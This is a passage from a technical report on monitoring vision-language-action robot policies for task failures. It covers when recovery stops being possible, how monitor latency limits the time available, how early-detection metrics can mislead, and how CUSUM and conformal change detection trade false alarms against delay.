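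Most states received only four restarts at first, and those near the boundary received 16. Since a few lucky successes could make a hopeless state look recoverable, Q was estimated cautiously, using the lower quartile of its plausible values. With p = 0.5, a state counts as recoverable if at least three of four restarts succeed, or ten of 16. In one failed rollout, the last recoverable state was at step 48, and the state at step 56 did not qualify. With OpenVLA-OFT, states were saved every eight steps, which also limits how precisely this method can locate the point of no return.

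They compared letting the policy continue with first running a fixed script that makes the robot freeze, set down and release whatever it may be holding, and draw back before the policy resumes. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO tasks with altered scenes and sensor noise, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. Only 14 of these failures contained a saved state from which the policy alone was likely enough to succeed. Adding the script raised the number to 34. So in 20 failures only the script offered a good enough chance of success, and in the other 32 neither option did from any saved state.

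In 52 of the 66 failures, the policy alone did not meet the cautious 50% standard from any saved state, even the earliest. In many of these, the policy was probably certain or nearly certain to fail before the robot made a visible mistake, since the altered conditions could affect it from its first image. For such rollouts, the useful window opens almost immediately, and whether it stays open long enough depends entirely on the fallback.

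In other test conditions, fewer failures were recoverable with the script than when the policy continued without it. The script uses 20 or 30 of the 220 steps allowed for the task, and it makes the robot put down objects it may have been holding properly.

When a simulator resets the scene after an alarm, the new attempt can succeed however late the alarm came, so a late alarm wastes only time. But each false alarm discards an attempt that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated that even an ideal monitor, which recognized every failure at the first step, would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful rollouts. The limit is this low because their policies rarely failed and the calculation counted only time and resets. If a late alarm meant a broken robot, more false alarms would be worth accepting.

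Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, also restarted from saved states, but only with the policy itself. They studied OpenVLA on LIBERO's ten long tasks and defined the point of no return as the moment when the policy's estimated chance of success fell to 10% or less and stayed there. The policy is almost certain to fail from then on, so in this report's terms that moment marks the start of the useful window, not its end.

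Their monitor estimated the failure probability from OpenVLA's internal features and raised an alarm after two high values in a row. With a threshold of 0.5, it gave a warning before that moment in 88% of failed rollouts, with a median lead of 190 steps, but it also raised alarms in 64% of successful rollouts. With a threshold of 0.9, it raised alarms in only 14% of successful rollouts, but it warned in time in only 33% of failed ones, with a median lead of 70 steps. Some of the later alarms would still have been useful if a person or a recovery routine could take over after the policy had gone wrong. Even some of the warnings counted as in time would have come too late to save a ceramic mug from breaking if help was slow.

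*RoboRecover* (2026) replays the recorded actions from the start of a rollout until it reaches a difficult state, then hands control to the policy under test. It measures how well policies recover from chosen points but does not search for the last point from which recovery is possible. For failures caused by a planned disturbance, *CheckVLA* uses annotators to mark the failure onset but sets the irreversibility time from test results, so the measure does not depend on anyone's opinion about what could have been saved. For failures that arise naturally, it has to rely on annotators for both times.

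Real robots pose the same difficulty, since a falling mug can't be returned to the same point in mid-air for another attempt. Calling a person is one of the most common fallback plans, but a person can't take over in 100,000 restarts. In these cases, the point of no return remains a judgement based on reaction times and what the fallback is known to do.

### How much time the monitor has

The fallback must start by the point of no return, and the camera image that triggers it must be captured earlier because the monitor needs time to compute the score. If the robot cannot interrupt an action chunk, it must also finish the current one before starting the fallback.

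For the ceramic mug, the gripper has to start tightening by 7.2 − 0.5 = 6.7 s. Suppose a policy step lasts 0.4 s and the score takes 0.04 s to compute. In the worst case, the wait is a full policy step, so the last useful image is taken at 6.7 − 0.4 − 0.04 = 6.26 s. If the score takes 1.45 s, the last useful image is taken at 4.85 s, more than a second before the mug begins to slip.

Both computing times were measured. Xu and colleagues found that their score for how unfamiliar the observations are took 0.04 s per step on one simulated task and 0.033 s on another. Agia's action-consistency score took 1.45 s on the same graphics processor, because the policy had to generate 256 action chunks each time. Xu and colleagues considered this too slow for their real robot and left the score out of their tests on it. The VLA-TuG monitor from *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action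 Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* takes only 0.12 milliseconds, since it reads features the policy has already computed. The 0.4 s policy step also comes from that study, where each step covers eight actions at 20 per second.

| Time to compute the score | Last useful image if the robot finishes the chunk | Last useful image if it can break off the chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 ms | 6.30 s | 6.70 s |
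| 0.04 s | 6.26 s | 6.66 s |
| 1.45 s | 4.85 s | 5.25 s |

Cutting the scoring time from 0.04 s to 0.12 ms gains only 0.04 s in the mug example. Letting the robot interrupt an action chunk gains ten times as much. Once computing a score takes much less time than a policy step, making it faster hardly helps, as the VLA-TuG study also points out.

Computing times depend heavily on the set-up. In the VLA-TuG tests, the action-consistency score took 21.3 milliseconds, about a seventieth of the 1.45 s that Xu and colleagues measured, probably because the policy, the hardware or the number of sampled chunks differed. At that speed, the last useful image would be from 6.28 s. A score that takes 1.45 s is still being computed when the next three images arrive, so the monitor can use only every fourth image unless several computations run in parallel.

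Even the fast monitors have little time to detect the slip. If the robot has to finish its chunk and the score takes 0.04 s, an image that shows the slip early enough for recovery must come between 6.0 and 6.26 s. Images come every 0.4 s, so there is only a 65% chance that one falls in this interval, and the mug in it would have been slipping for at most 0.26 s. If the alarm requires two high scores in a row, as in the monitor of Rogers and colleagues, the first image has to come by 5.86 s, before the slip, so the monitor has to respond to an earlier sign, such as a poor grip or a fast swing.

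For the plastic mug, a person can start as late as 17.0 s, and either 0.04 s or 1.45 s of computing leaves many seconds to spare. A vision-language model that takes 14 seconds per answer, like GPT-4o in Agia's tests, would still be too slow, because it would have to work from an image taken at 2.6 s, long before anything had happened.

Slow responses are practical if the robot can first pause without making the situation worse. In the bowl-drainer task, VLA-TuG's alarm paused the policy while the gripper still held the bowl. A correction then moved the arm towards the correct compartment, and the policy finished the task. The study shows only examples of this and gives no success rate. Pausing works here because a firmly gripped bowl stays in place, but a mug that is already slipping would continue to slip during the pause.

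## How early detection is measured

Lead time shows directly whether an alarm left enough time to recover, but computing it requires knowing the point of no return, which researchers rarely do. Some published evaluations instead compare the alarm time with the episode length, and others compare it with the labelled failure onset. These measures can rank the same detectors in opposite orders, and some give good scores to detectors that raise alarms based only on elapsed time or at random.

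### The time of the alarm

The simplest measure is the mean alarm time. If n failed rollouts had an alarm, at steps t₁ to tₙ, then

mean alarm time = (t₁ + … + tₙ) / n.

The normalised alarm time is the alarm time divided by the time limit, so it is 0 for an alarm at the start and 1 for an alarm at the limit. Römer and colleagues report this measure averaged over detected failures only. It can be averaged over tasks of different lengths, but it doesn't show how many seconds passed before the alarm. An alarm at 0.3 comes about 8 seconds into an episode with a 26-second limit and 18 seconds into one with a 60-second limit.

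Leaving missed failures out of the mean detection time can make a detector look faster when it has become worse. Suppose half of a policy's failures are obvious and trigger an alarm at 0.2, and the other half are subtle and trigger one at 0.8, so the mean is 0.5. An operator then raises the alarm threshold. The obvious failures now trigger alarms at 0.3, and the subtle ones trigger none. The mean falls to 0.3, although half of the alarms have disappeared and the rest come later.

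Römer and colleagues guard against this by putting the mean time in brackets whenever the detection rate or the share of successes without an alarm is below 0.4. This flags extreme cases, but the detector in the example detects half of the failures, so its mean would not be bracketed. *VLA-FAIL* counts each missed failure as an alarm at time 1, because the failure is obvious once the time is up. This rule correctly raises the mean in the example from 0.5 to 0.65.

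Either version of the measure is meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every rollout has a mean alarm time of 0, the best possible value.

### Combining timing with accuracy

Balanced accuracy ignores timing. Römer and colleagues therefore propose timestep-wise accuracy, which credits each true alarm with 1 minus its normalised time instead of a full point. If d is the detection rate, c the share of successful rollouts without an alarm and m the mean normalised alarm time over the detected failures, the two measures are

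balanced accuracy = (d + c) / 2

timestep-wise accuracy = (d × (1 − m) + c) / 2.

The table compares four invented detectors. Detector B is only a timer that raises an alarm when the time limit arrives.

| Detector | Detection rate | Successes without an alarm | Mean time | Balanced accuracy | Timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| B (timer) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
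| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.705 |

Balanced accuracy ranks the timer first, followed by A, C and D. The timer makes no errors, because a rollout still unfinished at the time limit has failed by definition, but its alarms come too late to be useful. Timestep-wise accuracy ranks C first, followed by D, A and the timer.

D comes second even though it raises false alarms in 40% of successful rollouts, because timestep-wise accuracy weighs earlier alarms against false alarms at a fixed rate. At a detection rate of 0.9, moving every alarm forward by a tenth of the time limit improves the score as much as lowering the false-alarm rate by 9 percentage points. D's alarms come half the time limit before A's, which is equivalent to a 45-point reduction, while its false-alarm rate is only 30 points higher.

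The false-positive rate does not depend on how often the policy fails. Suppose the policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 rollouts. A and D each detect 90 of the 100 failures, but A raises 90 false alarms and D raises 360. D's operator therefore handles three extra false alarms for each failure detected earlier.

The ranking also depends on the time limit. Suppose the experimenters double the limit and every alarm still comes at the same step, and so the same number of steps from the mistake that caused it. The normalised times halve, so A and C tie at 0.765 and D drops behind both to 0.73.

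### Episode length as a hidden clue

Successful rollouts end when the robot completes the task, while failed ones usually run to the time limit. Any score that grows with time can therefore separate the two without detecting any mistakes.

Suppose a score rises by 1 at every policy step, whatever the robot does. Successful rollouts take 20 to 30 steps, and failed ones run to the limit of 60. With a threshold just above 30, the alarm comes at step 31 of every failed rollout and never in a successful one. Balanced accuracy is 1, and timestep-wise accuracy is 0.74, higher than for any detector in the table. The score is somewhat useful because it shows when an attempt is taking unusually long. But if the robot drops a cup at step 5, the alarm still comes at step 31.

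Real scores can behave similarly when they accumulate. Agia's action-consistency score, for example, adds up the disagreement between consecutive action chunks over all past steps. Even successful rollouts contain some disagreement, so the total keeps rising and peaks at the last step. Conformal calibration then sets the threshold near the final total of a long successful rollout. If disagreement builds up at the same rate in a failed rollout, the alarm cannot come until that rollout has lasted about as long as the successful one.

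Römer and colleagues compared accumulated scores with sums over a sliding window of recent steps, using the same kind of constant conformal threshold for both. Accumulation sometimes made detection more accurate but also made it much slower. Accumulation worked much better on tasks where failed rollouts lasted far longer than successful ones, and they conclude that accumulated scores distinguish failures mainly by their length.

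This explanation is plausible, but it rests on indirect evidence from a pattern across five tasks. Accumulation also averages out noise, which could itself improve accuracy. A more direct test would add a baseline that uses only elapsed time, or cut the failed rollouts to the length of the successful ones before scoring them.

Using only the latest step avoids accumulation. But when Römer and colleagues tried this, most successful rollouts raised false alarms because a single odd image was enough to cross the threshold. Alarms came only slightly earlier than with the window.

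A window reduces but does not remove the effect of length, because a noisy score has more chances to cross the threshold in a longer rollout. If an uninformative score has a 0.5% chance of crossing it at each step, independently of the other steps, it raises an alarm in 14% of 30-step rollouts and 26% of 60-step ones. If successful rollouts last 30 steps and failed ones last 60, the detection rate is almost twice the false-alarm rate.

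### Measures that cover many thresholds

Mean alarm time and timestep-wise accuracy describe a detector at one threshold. A poorly chosen threshold can make a good score look bad, so some evaluations combine results from many thresholds into one number.

*VLA-FAIL* introduces the area under the penalised detection time curve, or AUCPDT. Lower values are better. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each threshold, find the normalised time of the first alarm in every failed rollout and count a miss as 1. The average is the penalised detection time, PDT.
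2. For the same threshold, compute the precision, P, which is the share of rollouts with an alarm that really failed.
3. Discard a threshold if another one does at least as well on both precision and PDT and better on one of them.
4. Sort the remaining thresholds by precision and add up (Pₖ − Pₖ₋₁) × PDTₖ.

The sum runs from a precision equal to the failure rate up to a precision of 1. It starts at the failure rate because that is the precision of raising an alarm at the first step of every rollout. If no threshold produces only true alarms, the last part of the sum uses a PDT of 1, which corresponds to raising no alarms.

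Suppose two of four rollouts fail. At the lowest threshold, all four trigger an alarm immediately, so the precision is 0.5. At a higher threshold, both failures and one success trigger an alarm, the precision is 0.67 and the PDT is 0.3. At a third, higher still, only the two failures trigger an alarm, the precision is 1 and the PDT is 0.6. AUCPDT is then 0.17 × 0.3 + 0.33 × 0.6, or about 0.25. A fourth, even higher threshold that missed one failure and delayed the alarm for the other would also have a precision of 1 but a later PDT, so the third step would discard it.

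AUCPDT and timestep-wise accuracy treat missed failures the same way. The term d × (1 − m) in timestep-wise accuracy equals 1 − PDT, so it is zero for both a missed failure and an alarm at the time limit. The two metrics differ in how they count false alarms and in whether they cover one threshold or many.

The worst possible AUCPDT is 1 minus the failure rate, because the sum covers only that range of precision. Failure rates differ between tasks, so AUCPDT values from different tasks are not comparable. In *VLA-FAIL*'s test on a real-robot task called Blocks with X-VLA, another VLA, the action-consistency score carried no useful signal and had an AUCPDT of 0.46. On a drawer task with π0.5, nearly the same value, 0.45, was the best result of the six methods in the main comparison.

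*VLA-FAIL* avoids onset labels on the grounds that they take a lot of work and are arbitrary when a robot may retry a failed step. The drawback is that AUCPDT counts every earlier alarm as an improvement, even one raised before anything in the scene could have revealed the failure.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use two other measures to test a detector that takes only the policy's actions, the instruction and the elapsed time as inputs. For the first, they vary the false-alarm target from 2% to 95% and plot the F1 score against the normalised alarm time. F1 combines precision and detection rate:

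F1 = 2 × true alarms / (2 × true alarms + false alarms + misses).

They summarize the curve by its hypervolume, which is the area of all combinations of F1 and alarm time that some point on the curve equals or beats. A single point covers an area of F1 × (1 − time). If half of all rollouts fail, detector C from the table has an F1 of 0.78 and covers 0.62. Raising an alarm at the first step of every rollout gives an F1 of 0.67 at time 0, so it covers 0.67, more than C. If only one rollout in ten fails, C covers 0.43 and the first-step alarm covers 0.18. As with AUCPDT, a hypervolume is hard to interpret without knowing the failure rate of the rollouts.

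The early-window AUC measures early detection without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher maximum score in its first quarter than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score should give an AUC of 50%. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, the average failure began well after the first quarter, so a high AUC would mostly reflect warning signs that appeared before the failure began.

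However, episode length can affect this measure too. Huang and colleagues describe the window as a fraction of each rollout. If that means a fraction of the rollout's own final length, the window covers 15 steps of a 60-step failure but 8 steps of a 32-step success. The clock that rises by 1 per step then reaches 15 in the failure and 8 in the success, and its early-window AUC is 100% if all failures outlast all successes. Random noise drawn independently at each step would peak higher in the failure with probability 15/23, or 65%.

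ActProbe's inputs include the share of the time limit that has passed, so rollout length could explain part of its result. A window with a fixed number of steps would remove this advantage and be closer to real use, where a rollout's final length is unknown while it is running.

### Measures based on the failure onset

Onset labels make it possible to compare each alarm with the failure it is supposed to announce. The detection delay of a rollout is

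detection delay = alarm time − failure onset,

which is negative for an early alarm and undefined for a miss. The early detection rate is the share of all failed rollouts in which the delay is zero or negative, so late alarms and misses both lower it.

Comparing the average alarm time with the average failure onset is much weaker evidence of early detection than comparing the two times within each failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, which introduced VLA-TuG, points out that *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* use annotated failure times only in aggregate or as illustrations. The average alarm can come before the average onset even when most alarms are late. Suppose four failures begin at steps 10, 10, 10 and 50, and their alarms come at steps 14, 14, 14 and 18. The mean alarm time is 15 and the mean onset is 20, so the detector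 appears to be 5 steps early. But three of the four alarms are late, so the early detection rate is only 25%.

Missed failures can distort a comparison between the mean alarm time and the mean failure onset. Suppose a detector raises an alarm at step 15 for a failure that began at step 10, and misses another failure that began at step 50. If the mean alarm time covers only the detected failure but the mean onset covers both, the means are 15 and 30. The detector then appears to be 15 steps early, although its only alarm came 5 steps late.

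The VLA-TuG study avoids these problems by judging each rollout against its own onset. It then combines the results from different thresholds. If E(x) is the early detection rate at a false-alarm rate of x, its main measure is

early-detection area = (1 / 0.4) × ∫ E(x) dx, from x = 0 to x = 0.4.

The integral stops at a 40% false-alarm rate because the researchers consider a detector with more false alarms impractical. Dividing the integral by 0.4 gives a score of 100% to a detector that catches every failure by its onset at every false-alarm rate in this range.

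A monitor that raises alarms at random scores 20%. Suppose it raises an alarm at the first step of each rollout with probability x and raises none otherwise. Its false-alarm rate and early detection rate are then both x, because an alarm at the first step can't come after the onset. The integral of x from 0 to 0.4 is 0.08, and 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.2. A score of 40% is therefore only a quarter of the way from chance (20%) to perfect (100%).

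In the VLA-TuG study, a baseline that compares the policy's internal features with clusters from successful and failed training rollouts scored exactly this level, 20.0%, on one set of unseen tasks, with no variation between test splits. The baseline's output was probably constant on those tasks, or nearly so.

Several other methods scored below 20% on unseen tasks, but they are not necessarily less informative than a coin flip. A detector that caught every failure one second after its onset, with no false alarms, would have an early-detection area of 0, yet it would be much more useful than a coin flip for noticing that a robot has frozen. A low value can mean either that a method's score carries little information or that its alarms are reliable but late, and the ordinary detection rate is needed to tell which.

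The area also gives false-alarm rates of 30 to 40% the same weight as rates below 10%, where many operators would want to work. Suppose one detector catches 30% of failures early at every false-alarm rate. Another catches none early at false-alarm rates below 10%, but half of them at every higher rate. The second has the larger area, 37.5% compared with 30%, but it gives no early warnings to an operator who accepts at most 5% false alarms. In the VLA-TuG study, the real robot's calibration sets contained only 12 to 14 successful rollouts, so the curves start at a false-alarm rate of about 8% and don't cover stricter settings.

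### Measuring against the point of no return

Of all the measures in this section, only the lead time uses the point of no return:

lead time = point of no return − alarm time.

Timestep-wise accuracy, AUCPDT, hypervolume, the early-window AUC and the early detection rate don't measure whether a warning comes before the point of no return. Rogers and colleagues did compare their warnings with such a point, but only for the policy continuing without help.

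Lead time equals the time from the onset to the point of no return, minus the detection delay. In the slipping mug example, the onset is at 6.0 s, when the slip becomes visible. An alarm at 6.4 s has a detection delay of 0.4 s and counts as late in the early detection rate. The alarm's lead time is 10.6 s if the mug is plastic and all the fallbacks are available, 0.3 s if the mug is ceramic and the gripper can tighten, and −2.2 s if only a person can save the ceramic mug. An alarm at 5.0 s would count as early in all three cases but would still come 0.8 s too late for the person to save the mug.

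A rate that reflects this would count the failed rollouts with a lead time of zero or more. The next table gives that rate for the four invented detectors. For simplicity, it assumes that every alarm comes at the detector's mean time and that every failure has the same point of no return. Real alarms scatter around their mean, so a real evaluation needs the lead time of each rollout.

| Point of no return, as a share of the time limit | A | B (timer) | C | D |
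|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0% | 70% | 90% |

If recovery remains possible until 0.8, A is the best choice, because it catches as many failures in time as D with a quarter of the false alarms. If recovery ends at 0.4, A alarms too late to help, and the choice is between C and D. D catches 20 percentage points more failures in time than C but raises false alarms in 30 percentage points more of the successful rollouts. If recovery ends at 0.15, only D can help. Timestep-wise accuracy ranks C first in all three cases.

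## Why fewer false alarms mean later alarms

A monitor compares the failure score with its threshold at every policy step, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm in one rollout. Keeping the false-alarm rate low requires a threshold well above the scores of normal operation, and a failing robot's score takes longer to reach a higher threshold. Sequential change detection, the branch of statistics that studies how to detect changes in a data stream quickly, gives formulas for the added delay.

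### Repeated looks

Suppose a rollout lasts T policy steps, and a robot that is working normally has a chance q of raising a false alarm at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one false alarm in the rollout is

α = 1 − (1 − q)^T.

With a false-alarm chance of q = 1% per step and T = 100 steps, the chance α of a false alarm during the rollout is 63%. Solving for q gives q = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/T), so a 5% target for α requires a q of 0.051%, which is close to α/T. For a rollout of 1,000 steps, q must be 0.005%. The maximum-score threshold already includes this correction because it is calibrated on whole rollouts.

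### A threshold on single scores

Suppose a robot's failure scores are all independent and, while the robot works normally, follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When a failure begins, the mean rises by δ and stays there. A one-step threshold c raises an alarm as soon as a single score exceeds c.

For α = 5% and T = 100, the threshold c has to be 3.28, which a normal score exceeds with probability 0.051%. If δ = 2, a failing score exceeds c when it is more than 1.28 above its own mean. This happens 10% of the time, so the average wait is 1/0.1, or 10 steps. For α = 20%, c drops to 2.84, a failing score exceeds it 20% of the time, and the average wait is 5 steps. These waits count the onset step as step 1, so they are one step longer than the detection delay defined earlier.

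| False-alarm target α | Threshold c | Chance of an alarm per failing step | Average wait | Alarm within 5 steps of the onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.72 | 4% | 23 steps | 20% |
| 5% | 3.28 | 10% | 10 steps | 41% |
| 10% | 3.07 | 14% | 7 steps | 53% |
| 20% | 2.84 | 20% | 5 steps | 67% |

The last column matters most if recovery becomes impossible soon after a failure starts. If that happens at the fifth failing step, a monitor with a 1% target raises the alarm in time for one failure in five, and a monitor with a 20% target does so for two in three. The waits also vary widely around their average. With α = 5%, 35% of failures take more than 10 steps to trigger an alarm and 12% take more than 20.

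The size of the shift changes the result far more than α does. If δ = 0.5 and α = 5%, a failing score crosses the threshold only 0.27% of the time, so the average wait would be 372 steps, but the rollout ends after 100. The monitor therefore catches only 24% of failures that begin at the first step and 13% of those that begin halfway through. If δ = 5, a failing score crosses the threshold 96% of the time, so the alarm nearly always comes at the first failing step.

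### Adding up the evidence

A one-step threshold uses only the latest score. Ten scores in a row of about 2 would be extremely unlikely for a robot working normally, but none of them would reach the threshold of 3.28. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule adds up the evidence from successive steps.

Let f₀ be the probability density of a normal score and f₁ that of a failing score. The log-likelihood ratio of a score x is log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive if x fits a failure better and negative if it fits normal operation better. In the Gaussian example it equals δx − δ²/2, or 2x − 2 when δ = 2. If ℓₜ is the log-likelihood ratio at step t, CUSUM computes

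Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), starting from C₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when Cₜ reaches a threshold h. The maximum with 0 discards evidence for normal operation, so a long trouble-free stretch doesn't have to be offset when a failure begins.

Suppose the first three scores are 0.3, 1.5 and −0.4, and the next three, after the failure begins, are 2.4, 1.6 and 2.9. The log-likelihood ratios are −1.4, 1.0 and −2.8, then 2.8, 1.2 and 3.8, so C is 0, 1.0 and 0, then 2.8, 4.0 and 7.8. With a threshold of 7.6, the alarm comes at the third failing step. None of the six scores exceeds the one-step threshold of 3.28.

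The value 7.6 follows from the false-alarm target. Cₜ is the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios that starts at any earlier step and runs up to t, or 0 if all those sums are negative. While the robot works normally, a sum from one given starting step has a chance of at most e^(−h) of ever reaching h, a result known as Ville's inequality. A false alarm within T steps requires at least one of T starting steps to produce such a sum, so its probability is at most T × e^(−h). Setting this equal to α gives

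h = log(T/α),

with natural logarithms. For T = 100 and α = 5%, h = log 2,000 = 7.6. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove a bound of the same form for their own detectors, which limits the chance of a false alarm in proportion to the number of steps.

Once the failure has begun, each step adds the average log-likelihood ratio of a failing score. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a measure of how easily failing scores can be told apart from normal ones. In the Gaussian example D = δ²/2. The delay is therefore about

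log(T/α) / D.

For δ = 2, D is 2, so the delay is about 3.8 steps at α = 5% and 3.1 at α = 20%.

| Shift δ | One-step threshold, α = 5% | One-step threshold, α = 20% | CUSUM, α = 5% | CUSUM, α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 372 steps | 105 steps | 61 steps | 50 steps |
| 2 | 10 steps | 5 steps | 3.8 steps | 3.1 steps |
| 5 | 1 step | 1 step | 1 step | 1 step |

The CUSUM figures involve two approximations. The threshold log(T/α) is higher than necessary, because sums from neighbouring starting steps share most of their terms and tend to cross together. Dividing by D ignores the overshoot, the amount by which the sum exceeds the threshold when the alarm is raised. At δ = 2 these errors nearly cancel, and a finer approximation gives about 3.6 steps instead of 3.8. At δ = 0.5, a CUSUM with a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% would need roughly 35 steps rather than 61. At δ = 5 the formula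 gives 0.6 steps, which is too low because detecting a failure takes at least one failing score.

Reducing false alarms also delays CUSUM, but much less than it delays a one-step threshold. Each halving of α adds (log 2)/D steps, which is 0.35 steps at δ = 2 and 5.5 steps at δ = 0.5. Doubling the episode length adds the same delay. Tightening α from 20% to 5% at δ = 2 delays CUSUM by 0.7 steps and the one-step threshold by 5 steps. A score that better separates failing from normal behavior reduces the delay added by a strict false-alarm target.

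### What the classical theorems say

Page proposed CUSUM in 1954. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) summarizes the theory that followed. The theory measures false alarms by the average run length, the mean number of steps before a false alarm if nothing ever changes. It usually measures speed by Lorden's 1971 worst-case delay, the mean delay for the least favourable onset time and preceding scores. For CUSUM, the worst case occurs when the sum is 0 at the onset.

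Lorden showed that if the average run length must be at least γ, no rule can keep this worst-case delay below about (log γ)/D when γ is large. Requiring fewer false alarms therefore raises the minimum delay for every rule. CUSUM attains Lorden's bound, and in 1986 Moustakides proved that it has the smallest possible worst-case delay at all values of γ, not just large ones. Both results assume independent scores and known densities f₀ and f₁.

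The Shiryaev–Roberts rule, from the 1960s, adds up the likelihood ratios from all starting steps, while CUSUM keeps only the largest. Shin and colleagues note that the Shiryaev–Roberts rule isn't exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, though it has strong optimality properties as false alarms become rare.

Average run length differs from the false-alarm rate per rollout. The one-step threshold with α = 5% has an average run length of 1/0.00051, or about 1,950 steps, although the rollout lasts only 100. An average run length of 100 steps would mean false alarms in 63% of successful rollouts. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas warn that a long average doesn't guarantee few early alarms. A rule that raises an alarm at the first step half the time, and otherwise after 10,000 steps, has an average run length of about 5,000 but raises a false alarm in half of all successful rollouts.

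Average run length suits a robot that drives all day and can tolerate an occasional false alarm. For a robot that attempts one task after another, the chance of a false alarm within T steps is more useful, and a threshold of log(T/α) keeps that chance at or below α.

### Where robot scores break the assumptions

A robot's successive failure scores are not independent, because the camera image changes little from one policy step to the next and consecutive action chunks overlap. With a one-step threshold, this dependence often makes false alarms less likely. If a high score tends to last several steps, 100 scores give fewer separate chances for a false alarm than 100 independent scores would, so a threshold that assumes independence is stricter than necessary.

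Dependence between scores can make CUSUM raise more false alarms. In the example with δ = 2, a score of 1.5 adds 1 to the sum, so eight such scores in a row raise a false alarm. Eight independent normal scores would all reach 1.5 less than once in a billion tries. But a robot that hesitates harmlessly for eight steps could regularly produce eight such scores, and a threshold of log(T/α) would then no longer bound the false-alarm rate.

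*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by applying the usual conformal calibration to the highest CUSUM sum of each successful rollout. Its score applies to VLAs that turn random noise into an action chunk in several small steps, and it measures how sharply the path from noise to action bends. With this calibration, the bound on false alarms holds however the scores within a rollout depend on each other, but the formula log(T/α)/D no longer gives the delay.

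The log-likelihood ratio is also unknown. Adibi, Maleki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quickest Change Detection with Diffusion-Integrated Scores* that a finite number of samples from before and after a change generally isn't enough to compute it. A robot's designer may have no samples from after the change, since a new failure can look unlike any earlier one, and then has to guess the size of the shift.

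A wrong guess about the size of the shift can make the monitor miss failures or detect them later. With a design shift of 2, each score adds 2x − 2. If the real shift is only 0.5, a failing score adds −1 on average, so the sum keeps falling back to 0 and the monitor misses most such failures. With a design shift of 0.5, each score adds 0.5x − 0.125. If the real shift is 2, the sum grows by 0.875 per step on average, and an alarm takes about 8.7 steps instead of the 3.8 it would take with a design shift of 2. In general, the sum in a Gaussian CUSUM tends to grow only when the real shift is more than half the design shift. A smaller design shift therefore lets the monitor detect smaller shifts, but it delays alarms for large ones.

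Rao and colleagues, for example, subtract the normal average and a quarter of the standard deviation from each score before adding it to the running total. For Gaussian scores, this corresponds to a design shift of half a standard deviation. *CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026), which applies CUSUM to a wheeled off-road robot, subtracts three standard deviations instead of a quarter. It estimates them in a way that limits the influence of outliers. If the scores were Gaussian, about 0.1% of normal values would exceed that level, but around 3% of the normal values in *CUSP* did. Kang and Seo therefore set their thresholds from data and do not rely on the classical optimality theorems.

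*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026) uses a more cautious method, replacing the unknown failing density with one chosen in advance to represent all the possible densities. This still requires knowing which densities are possible.

The theory also assumes a single moment at which one stable distribution gives way to another, but a robot's scores are not stable even in normal operation. Rao and colleagues found that π0.5's planned actions tend to split into several alternatives near physical contact, for example when the robot must decide when to close its gripper, so their score can rise during a good grasp. Failures can also be temporary. In many of their false alarms, the robot had stalled or missed a grasp and then recovered. CUSUM handles brief problems fairly well, because the sum falls back once the score does,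 but a long one can trigger an alarm before the robot recovers.

Lorden's bound describes very rare false alarms over very long runs, but robot episodes are short. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, successful π0.5 rollouts on LIBERO lasted 15.5 action chunks on average, and the time limits ranged from 28 to 52 chunks. With T = 52 and α = 10%, the CUSUM threshold is log 520, or 6.25. CUSUM reaches it in about 10 steps only if D is at least 0.63, which corresponds to a Gaussian shift of 1.1 standard deviations. CUSUM would eventually detect a much smaller shift in an endless stream, but a robot episode may end before it does.

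### Betting on ranks: conformal martingales

Some sequential methods bound false alarms without knowing the distribution of the scores. A conformal test martingale does this with a series of bets against the hypothesis that the robot is operating normally.

1. At each step, rank the new score among all scores so far. The conformal p-value is the share that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the scores are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.
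2. Start with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiply it at each step by a bet that pays more for small p-values but averages 1 if nothing has changed. One such bet is 0.5/√p, which multiplies the wealth by 5 at p = 0.01 and by 0.56 at p = 0.8.
3. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

The bets are fair during normal operation, so by Ville's inequality the wealth has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α, however long the monitor runs. For α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. This guarantee does not limit the detection delay.

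The delay can be very long, because fair bets usually lose a little. Under normal operation, the bet above lowers the logarithm of the wealth by an average of 0.19 per step, so after 50 steps the wealth is typically about 1/16,000. If a failure begins at that point, the wealth has to grow by a factor of more than 300,000 to raise an alarm, instead of 20. Measured in logarithms, that takes about four times as much evidence. CUSUM avoids this by never letting its sum fall below 0.

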